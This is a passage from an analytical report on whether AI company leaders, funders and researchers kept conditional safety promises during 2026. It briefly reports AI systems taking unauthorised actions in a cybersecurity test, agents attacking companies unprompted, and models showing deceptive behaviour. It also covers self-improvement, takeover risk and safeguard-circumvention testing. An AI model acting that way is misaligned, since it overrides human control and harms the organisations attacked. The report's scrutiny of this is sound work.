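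In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress stays steady because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend gives no strong grounds to expect a runaway process. This fits the aim of detecting recursive self-improvement, but it means AI could take over much of the research without triggering the rule.

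That summer, Anthropic paused some training although no rule required it to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers into security work since April. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), pretraining researchers also switched to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

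This resembles what the 2023 rule was supposed to produce. Work stopped because security had fallen behind, and some of it restarted only when security improved. The pause is also evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped the rule because it would never pause. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A written rule with thresholds had offered some of that predictability.

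On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The 2023 policy had named delayed release as one of its two remedies. But a company can still train stronger models while general release is paused. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

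The new goals have had some effect as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties combined, and the company itself judged whether it did.

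### Have the founders sounded the alarm?

Amodei's public statements became more urgent during 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough for it, but he rejected "doomerism" and said he believed deeply in people's ability to prevail. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he was calling the measures Anthropic had mostly campaigned for, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, "not enough".

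Also in June, the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society for the company, published a paper on recursive self-improvement that came closer to an alarm because it discussed stopping. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic did not call for an immediate pause by one lab, which it thought would change who was leading without giving society the chance to deliberate. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and Anthropic indicated that it would join such a slowdown. The labs would also need a way to check on each other, which is difficult because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Jack Clark, another co-founder, pointed out that bitter rivals had nonetheless managed to limit nuclear weapons.

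IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm* reported that Anthropic wanted a pause to give policymakers and safety researchers time to prepare. The company also said that no single lab could manage the danger. This was a serious warning from a company with a lot to lose from a slowdown. But the founders had promised in 2023 to raise the alarm about evidence that safety techniques do not work, whereas Anthropic argued in June that those techniques might not be ready in time.

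In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" when they attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the amount Anthropic had used in 2023 to define a catastrophe.

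Amodei did not read this as the near-pessimistic situation, though someone fairly could. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he was hopeful about alignment research. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would not have expected two years to help so much if he had thought the problem unsolvable.

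He was more explicit in November, when he said that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits were great, and he believed that people could build AI safely. He added, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This was a new unilateral promise, and a more demanding one than sounding an alarm. But it applies only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds, and he did not say what evidence would lead them to do so.

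In the 2023 essay, the founders wrote that they should assume the worst might be true until they had sufficient evidence against it. Amodei's belief that safe AI is possible is not such evidence. His defenders can answer that Anthropic has acted on the founders' assumption by studying its models' failures and publishing the results. They can also say that nobody has shown alignment to be impossible, and that claiming so without proof would be dishonest and waste the company's credibility. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the labs, thought the company was great if the problems were hard but within reach of its methods. If they went well beyond that, he wrote, things looked "rather grim for everyone".

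Sounding the alarm would also cost Anthropic much more now, because in October it filed to sell shares to the public. Telling investors that nobody can make its main product safe would destroy most of the company's value, and the people who would have to decide whether to tell them own a good deal of the company.

### The verdicts

The promise to pause was "rewritten before the trigger". Anthropic kept the rule in May 2025, when doing so required a moderate sacrifice, and withdrew it when its leaders foresaw a much larger one. Its pauses later in 2026 count in its favour, but they don't fulfil the promise because Anthropic had already withdrawn it.

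The verdict on the promise to sound the alarm is "cannot be judged". The founders have loudly warned the public that AI is moving too fast, but they had not specifically promised to do that. They have not said that alignment is intractable, and there is no proof that it is. They also never said what evidence would convince them that it is, so outsiders would have trouble showing that the alarm was due even if the evidence became much worse.

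## Funders: Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn

The people who funded the frontier labs' early work could not order a pause, as Anthropic's founders could, but some hoped their money would buy influence over safety. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and later helped invent the policies in which labs promised to pause. In 2026, at Anthropic, he led the work to remove that promise from the company's policy.

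### What a funder can promise

A funder can promise to stop funding a lab, oppose its management from a board seat, fund critics, or warn the public if the lab becomes reckless.

Threatening to withhold money works only while the lab needs the next payment. A donor who pays in instalments can hold back the rest, but an investor can't, because the company already has the money from selling the shares. If the investor sells them in protest, they pass to another owner and the company loses no money. Staying out of the next funding round hurts the company only if other investors stay out too. In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion, a thousand times what Open Philanthropy had given it.

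A funder can keep a board seat after the lab stops needing the funder's money, but a director has only one vote, which counts for less as a growing company adds directors. Anyone can fund critics or speak out without the lab's permission, though this is awkward for an investor whose shares gain value as the lab succeeds.

The dependence can also run the other way, with non-profits relying on money from an AI company's staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes charities that may receive large sums from Anthropic's staff. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that such donations made it harder to find impartial outside reviewers for Anthropic, because the non-profits able to do the work might be partly funded by its employees.

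### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about paying for safety research. The foundation proposed a larger arrangement, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years towards OpenAI's general costs and Karnofsky would join the board. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything OpenAI would do with the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

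The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a lab at the frontier would have far more influence than an organisation that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

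The closest thing to a condition was the plan for renewal. After three years, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy did not promise to do anything in particular if the answer was no. It did not say that Karnofsky would resign or that it would warn anyone.

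Withholding money also probably would not have worried OpenAI much. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was really getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement, and that the two organisations were validating each other. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, apparently with inside knowledge, was much friendlier to the grant but agreed that OpenAI did not depend on it. The commenter said Altman would love to have Open Philanthropy involved, but "no worries if not".

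Karnofsky's board seat gave him more formal power than the money did. In early 2018 OpenAI listed only four directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. He was on the board when OpenAI published its charter that April, but there is no public record of his part in the promise to assist a rival. The same commenter credited him with making room for safety and governance concerns and getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but warned that it is hard to tell what any one director changed. He left the board in 2021, two years before it dismissed Altman.

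### "We're Not Ready"

In his October 2023 essay "We're Not Ready", Karnofsky wrote that if everybody shared his views, governments would immediately halt work on more capable general-purpose AI, on the chips most useful for training it and on the algorithms that would improve it. Work would resume once there was a clear way to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would halt again before the next dangerous step. He thought these stops and starts might reasonably last for decades. He put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built advanced AI soon and on the existing course.

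He was much less sure about the pauses that politicians might actually adopt. He thought an American law against training runs larger than those of the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if other countries had not joined. He thought an executive order would be bad if it was poorly enforced, did not affect chips or algorithms, and was likely to be cancelled by the next administration. He had little confidence in either judgement and had not decided whether to campaign for any particular policy.

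These are conditions for approving of a pause, and Karnofsky did not promise to do anything if they were met. He came closest to a promise when he wrote that he would not want to be even a small obstacle if many more people came to agree with him.

In the meantime he backed responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people could support whether they expected danger soon or thought it far-fetched. He hoped to establish a "wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good", in a passage that commenters under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later quoted back to him. He also wrote that such policies were not enough by themselves and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies imposed on themselves.

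### If-then commitments

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* he explained that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. That September the Carnegie Endowment published his *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which set out the general scheme behind the scaling policies. An if-then commitment, a term he credited to another paper, is a pledge that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until they are.

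In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would then have to ensure that determined users could not get such advice from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If it could not, it should not even store the model, which would probably mean pausing development when the warning signs appeared.

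Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the experiment would involve making real weapons. Researchers can give volunteers a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 therefore used much easier questions, and when Anthropic's models later passed such tests, the company could not be sure whether they had the capability. Karnofsky suggested a safety margin like the one in Anthropic's first policy.

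Karnofsky wrote that no one should expect voluntary promises to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that the system would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. Until then, a lab could include an "escape clause" in its promises that released it if a less careful developer was close to building more capable models. He imagined that governments might be able to start writing such regulations in about two years, around late 2026.

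*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the idea further by proposing that companies behave as if they had written down their conditions in 2020, when people might have named deceptive behaviour by an AI as a reason to stop. Models have since shown such behaviour, so on this view the companies should pause now. The argument is useful for checking how far standards have slipped, but it can't show that anybody broke a promise, because its author wrote the conditions after the signs had appeared.

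### At Anthropic

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its scaling policy in late 2024 and joined the company full-time in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in February, when Anthropic was under pressure to improve its models quickly, that the company had hired Karnofsky, its president's husband. He says he started pushing that month for the changes that became version 3 of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause.

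He welcomed that change. In his February 2026 essay he wrote that he was excited about the new version and did not think "unilateral commitments were ever a good idea". He had wanted these policies to push companies into building safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to help people agree on how dangerous the models were. A voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals for them.

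His main reason for the change was the ambiguity of the evidence, which Anthropic also cited and which he called the "grey zone". He had come to expect a very long period in which a lab could neither show that its model was safe nor convince outsiders that it was dangerous. A lab that paused alone during that period would appear to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

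Karnofsky also thought the old targets had stopped motivating people. The rule had worked well for protection against jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, because that goal was hard but achievable. The goals for the next level were so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He compared this to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner does better by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

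| Question | Karnofsky in 2023 and 2024 | Karnofsky in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments force a pause? | Yes, worldwide and at once, if everyone shared his views | He still wanted much stronger regulation, but saw little political interest in it |
| Should a lab promise to pause alone? | It should promise to delay when safeguards are missing, and may add an escape clause | No, though pausing alone might turn out to be right in some situations |
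| What if the tests are unclear? | Leave a buffer and act before the danger is certain | Publish an honest estimate of the risk and keep the choice open |
| How would voluntary policies lead to laws? | Companies would agree on what safety requires, and regulators would build on that | Regulators would mostly require what companies already do |

### How much did he change his mind?

Critics commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the 2024 paper said "we will delay" with no exception for competition. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always relied on government action and had generally discussed escape clauses. The record mostly supports him. One of the angriest commenters said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but he made an exception for Karnofsky, who he said had been consistent with him over time.

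The escape clause that Karnofsky helped design in 2023 required any lab that used it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. In 2026 he wrote that he would tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk. Anthropic must still explain its decisions in published reports, but it no longer has to tell those groups that its work is unsafe, which is a loss for anyone who valued the old policy as an alarm.

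He also became more doubtful about fixed rules in general, having found binding commitments harder to get right than he had expected. He wanted safety policies to achieve as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". Otherwise, he argued, employees would follow the letter of the rules while ignoring their purpose, and might turn against safety work altogether. This is a reasonable concern for somebody running a policy inside a company. But working inside a company also tends to encourage such concerns, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of his change of mind came from better information.

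In 2023 Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Some commenters in 2026 were astonished that others discussed the new policy at length without mentioning how rich Anthropic's success would make him. The marriage can't explain the whole change, because he was already married to her when he wrote that he would like the world to stop. But Anthropic is worth far more now, and he works there. These are good reasons to check his arguments carefully. His argument about the grey zone holds up better than his claim that losing the threat of a pause would do little harm.

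He still thinks the world is handling AI terribly. He told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that humanity's performance, out of ten, was "probably pretty close to a 0". In February he wrote that catastrophic risk from the AI systems of the time was not high, and that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later, OpenAI's framework led it to slow work on Astra while competitors carried on. The delay lasted weeks, so he could fairly say it was not significant, but it suggests that written thresholds can affect companies' decisions more than he expected.

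### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, started investing in AI companies because he was afraid of AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) quoted him as saying he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, where his fund ended up owning about 1 per cent of the shares, and he led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, he also wanted a say in organisations that might take too much risk.

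Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy. He later said that being a director would have conflicted with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded.

Tallinn signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and was disappointed that the labs he had funded did not. Jack Clark answered that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed", because people at the labs were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. He considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious lab but was not sure that it or anyone else should be building such models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

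Three years later, in an interview with Hsu, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, Tallinn said the letter's organisers had chosen a six-month limit partly to make it obvious that even a short pause was not feasible without government intervention. If so, they had half expected the labs' refusal to stop.

By then Tallinn did not think that, as a shareholder, he could make a company do something it did not want to do. He told Hsu that Anthropic's board had grown and that each stakeholder had less of a voice. He praised the company's decision to delay its Mythos model as the first serious example of a lab restraining itself, but he had played no direct part in it. He had also given up, for the time being, on persuading American legislators directly, and was trying to build public demand for rules instead.

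Tallinn has defended his investments by saying that well-known AI founders never have trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have existed without him. He adds that he spends his profits on AI safety. Both points are plausible, but the first undermines his original plan. If careless investors would have paid for everything, his money did little to speed up AI, but it also gave him very little control.

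Tallinn's funding of Anthropic may also have had a downside that he saw from the beginning. When the company was founded, he worried that another lab would mean "proliferation". He said on Hsu's podcast that Hassabis had once hoped to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use that lead to work on safety, but that this became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI arrived.

### Dustin Moskovitz and the frontier

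Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He also invested in Anthropic's first round. He is not known to have said that he would sell his shares, stop funding or speak out under specific conditions.

People associate Moskovitz with a promise he thought Anthropic had made to him. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical forum post, Dario Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern described getting the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build the best models for research but release only second-best ones until a competitor caught up. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models available.

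An Anthropic employee disputed that any such policy had ever existed. He said that before joining, he had understood the company's approach as thinking carefully about when to release models, and had never believed that it would stay behind the frontier. Even according to the forum post, this was not a hard public commitment. Nobody has published Amodei's exact words, and "meaningfully" would be open to interpretation even if they had. Two people independently came away with the same message, which is decent evidence that Amodei said something reassuring but does not show that he made a promise.

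### The verdicts

The verdict on Karnofsky is "cannot be judged". Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant in the hope of gaining influence, and the if-then paper was a model for other people's promises. His remark about not standing in the way of a pause depended on a level of agreement that he did not think existed in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he later helped to remove, so the verdict on those commitments applies to the company and its founders. Karnofsky says he has a private document on when a lab should pause alone, which outsiders could hold him to if he published it.

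Tallinn's case "cannot be judged" either, because he never tied his money to a condition. He did use the one power a funder keeps, by publicly calling for a pause that would have bound companies he partly owned. Moskovitz's case also "cannot be judged", because no promise of his own is on record. The record of what Amodei told Moskovitz is too thin to judge Amodei.

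## Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman on AI that improves itself

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, invests in AI and, like Jaan Tallinn, cannot order a lab to stop. But he named a condition that would call for caution, which Tallinn did not do. In an ABC News interview on 15 December 2024, he said, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it." A year later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs a lab, Microsoft AI, made a firmer statement about much the same danger.

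By late 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the work of building AI. Whether this met their condition depends on what "self-improve" means, and neither man defined it when he spoke.

### The two statements

Schmidt was promoting a book on AI that he had written with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reports that he expected today's agents to give way to systems that make their own decisions. He thought the dangerous point would come when people told a computer to "learn everything and do everything". When the interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether such a system might resist, Schmidt replied that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, "metaphorically".

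He did not say who "we" were, and he asked only for serious thought. This is at most a weak promise, and the fair test is whether he urged people to consider unplugging the systems once they could improve themselves.

In the same interview, he predicted that AI systems might begin doing their own research within a year or two. A developer could then go from a thousand human scientists to a million artificial ones, and he thought it crucial that America win that race. In March 2026 he used nearly the same example to explain recursive self-improvement, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). So he wanted America to hurry towards something very like the event that was supposed to prompt people to unplug AI systems. He could answer that the danger lies in systems that choose their own goals, which a million obedient research agents would not do.

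Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft had joined the race to build superintelligence in November 2025, after a revised deal with OpenAI gave it more freedom. In December, Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft would not "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us" until it could prove the system would remain safe. Asked whether he would hold back a superintelligent product until he was confident that people could control it, he said he would, and called containment and alignment "red lines".

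Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) summarised Suleyman's statement as a pledge to halt the work if it posed a threat to people. That is weaker than what he said, because it would let Microsoft continue until somebody demonstrated a threat, whereas his wording requires Microsoft to demonstrate safety first. But such a proof is as far off as the ones Hassabis hoped for, and Microsoft would decide which systems had the "potential" to run away and therefore needed one.

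Suleyman also named three capabilities that would make AI systems riskier: setting their own goals, improving their own code and acting autonomously. At the time, he saw no sign of systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, but he expected such capabilities to emerge in the next five or perhaps ten years. He said developers should then proceed with caution, submit to more audits, involve governments and declare how close they were to all three. These steps are easier to check than the pledge to halt.

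### How much AI research AI does

In June 2026, alongside its public warning about recursive self-improvement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That figure does not measure how much of the research Claude led. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still described the automation of nearly all AI research and engineering as something that could happen soon, and that people across the industry still chose the research goals. OpenAI's automated research intern, announced on 6 September, still needed human help with most of its longer tasks.

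The most detailed evidence came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

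METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But when METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

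Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) points out that a company about to sell shares to the public also benefits from appearing to accelerate. METR took no payment for the work, but it could use only the data Anthropic gave it.

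On 20 November METR published separate tests of publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured "time horizons", meaning how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

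The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also updated its forecasts in November. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. But their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up one lab, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the update as a reaction to METR's report on Anthropic. The update and METR's report are therefore not independent findings.

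### Four meanings of self-improvement

| What "self-improvement" could mean | Evidence by early December 2026 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a lab's code | More than 80 per cent at Anthropic in June | Yes, at Anthropic |
| AI carries out whole research tasks | OpenAI's research intern, METR's time horizons | Partly, since people still set the goals and step in |
| AI makes a lab's overall progress faster | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | Probably |
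| AI develops its own successors without people | No known case | No |

A lab can pass one of these thresholds and still be far from the next. Suppose that writing code takes 40 per cent of a lab's working time, and that AI does 80 per cent of it instantly. The lab saves 32 per cent of its time but works only about one and a half times as fast, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

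Faster research becomes a runaway process only if each better model raises the pace again. If AI tools double the pace once, the lab continues at the doubled pace. Runaway progress is still a forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

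Even a written threshold can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If two organisations with access to internal data can disagree about a threshold that one of them wrote, a phrase from a television interview won't settle whether a condition has been met.

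Schmidt has moved between these meanings. In April 2025, four months after the ABC interview, he spoke at an event held by a think tank he had founded. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quoted him as saying, "The computers are now doing self-improvement." According to a transcript titled *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he said that AI was writing 10 to 20 per cent of the code in OpenAI's and Anthropic's research programmes, and that this was "called recursive self improvement".

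By that December he was using a much stricter definition. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reported that he defined recursive self-improvement as a system "learning on its own" and said this was "not true today". In March 2026 he said that it was not happening yet. Then, at the end of November, a post on X quoted him as saying, "It's occurring now, this month." Mark (2026) reproduced the post in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, but a repost of a clip is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

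Sam Altman has also been inconsistent. In July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and in December that humanity was on the eve of it, according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In the December interview he described "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a button that nobody had yet pushed, and he was not very confident that pushing it would go well.

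### What the two men did in 2026

Schmidt called recursive self-improvement "terrifying" in March, but in the same conversation he said that no government or single company could stop AI, which is hard to reconcile with asking people to think about unplugging it. He also said he had started a data-centre company with friends after becoming interested in America's shortage of electricity, which one estimate put at 92 gigawatts by 2030. The company gives him a commercial interest in keeping AI running.

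Schmidt's public message that autumn was mostly about business. He told Norway's sovereign wealth fund that the AI boom was not a bubble and that companies and countries unable to adapt would be left behind, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) reported. In November he complained that the industry did a terrible job of marketing its benefits, according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. He is not known to have sold any AI investments over safety. In September Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) reported that, when asked about a future in which AI became too advanced for people to understand, he said to switch it off. That repeats his 2024 advice, though the remark may predate the report.

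Suleyman spent much of the year warning about a different danger. In September he argued that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He worries that a model will be harder to control if its makers treat it as possibly conscious. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reported his call for an "urgent public debate". He may well be right, but this warning concerned a competitor's choices and required nothing of Microsoft.

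On 7 December Suleyman told a Fortune conference that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters". He also said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or perhaps three months behind the frontier, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. The reason he gave was that being at the very front is too expensive, rather than that caution required a delay. At the rate METR measured, three months is less than one doubling of the time horizon. Microsoft also has to speed up to stay a fixed distance behind a frontier that is speeding up. Suleyman expected training runs with 1,000 times today's computing power and said they were already "baked into the system".

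### The judgement on a loose reading

On a loose reading, a system improves itself when AI does a large part of the work that produces better AI. On this reading, Schmidt's condition was met by April 2025, by his own account, and the evidence has become far stronger since. He did keep raising the question of limits. At Harvard in December 2025, he said that somebody would have to "raise their hand" and say that things had gone too far, but that people had not agreed where that point was. He did not say that things had gone too far himself, and three months later he told an audience that nobody could stop AI. His reported advice to switch AI off concerned a future system, not existing ones. The verdict would be "not kept", which is a little harsh given how little he had promised.

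There would also be a case against Suleyman. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies without being told to. His pledge covers only Microsoft's systems, but a lab two or three months behind probably has models with similar abilities or soon will. Microsoft is not known to have stopped developing any model on these grounds, or to have proved one safe. The pledge to halt would count as "not kept". His call for caution and openness would count as "partly kept", since he asked for a public debate and disclosed roughly how far Microsoft was from the frontier, but not how close it was to the three capabilities.

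### The judgement on a strict reading

On a strict reading, a system improves itself only when it can develop its successors without people. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said in August 2026 that the technology was far from that point. 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Sekhon called AI's existing role in designing parts of other models a "precursor", like using steam engines to build the next steam engines. On this reading, neither Schmidt nor Suleyman would yet have had to act, and both promises "cannot be judged".

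This reading fits Schmidt's original remark better than Suleyman's, because Schmidt was talking about computers that run on their own and decide what they want to do. Suleyman said Microsoft would not develop a system with the potential to run away, and a system can have that potential before it has replaced every researcher.

The strict reading also makes the promises much less useful. By the time a system can build its successors alone, people may have little time to act, and Stephanopoulos's question about whether it would let them becomes serious. Companies also have a strong reason to go past that point. Sekhon described recursive self-improvement, which Schmidt thought should make people consider pulling the plug, as the core investment thesis behind the industry's spending. Google alone was spending about $200 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026.

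The verdict on both men is "trigger disputed". Schmidt could resolve his case by saying which of his definitions he meant. Suleyman could resolve his by publishing what Microsoft would accept as proof of safety and which of its models need that proof.

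## Researchers who said what would make them leave or speak out

Unlike Suleyman, a researcher at a frontier lab can usually do little more than refuse a task, criticise their employer or resign. Any of these counts as keeping a conditional promise only if the researcher recorded the condition beforehand. A resignation letter gives reasons only after the researcher has decided to leave, so nobody could have used it to predict the resignation or hold the researcher to a commitment.

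The best-known people to leave over safety gave clear reasons, but there is no public record that any of them had said beforehand what would make them leave.

### The OpenAI resignations of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising OpenAI, and so risked losing equity that made up a large part of his family's wealth. His refusal helped make those agreements public.

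Jan Leike left the next month. He had led the Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to make AI safe once it became smarter than people. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Leike said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that his team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI disbanded the team that May. Leike did not publicly warn that he would leave if the computing power failed to arrive, though this would have been a good condition to set because it is easy to check. He soon joined Anthropic, where he continued to do frontier research.

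William Saunders, who worked on the same team, came closer to writing down conditions. His *Principles for the AGI Race* describes a discussion of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework in which a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a model at the Critical level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models rated High or Critical unless it first reduced the risk, and OpenAI agreed.

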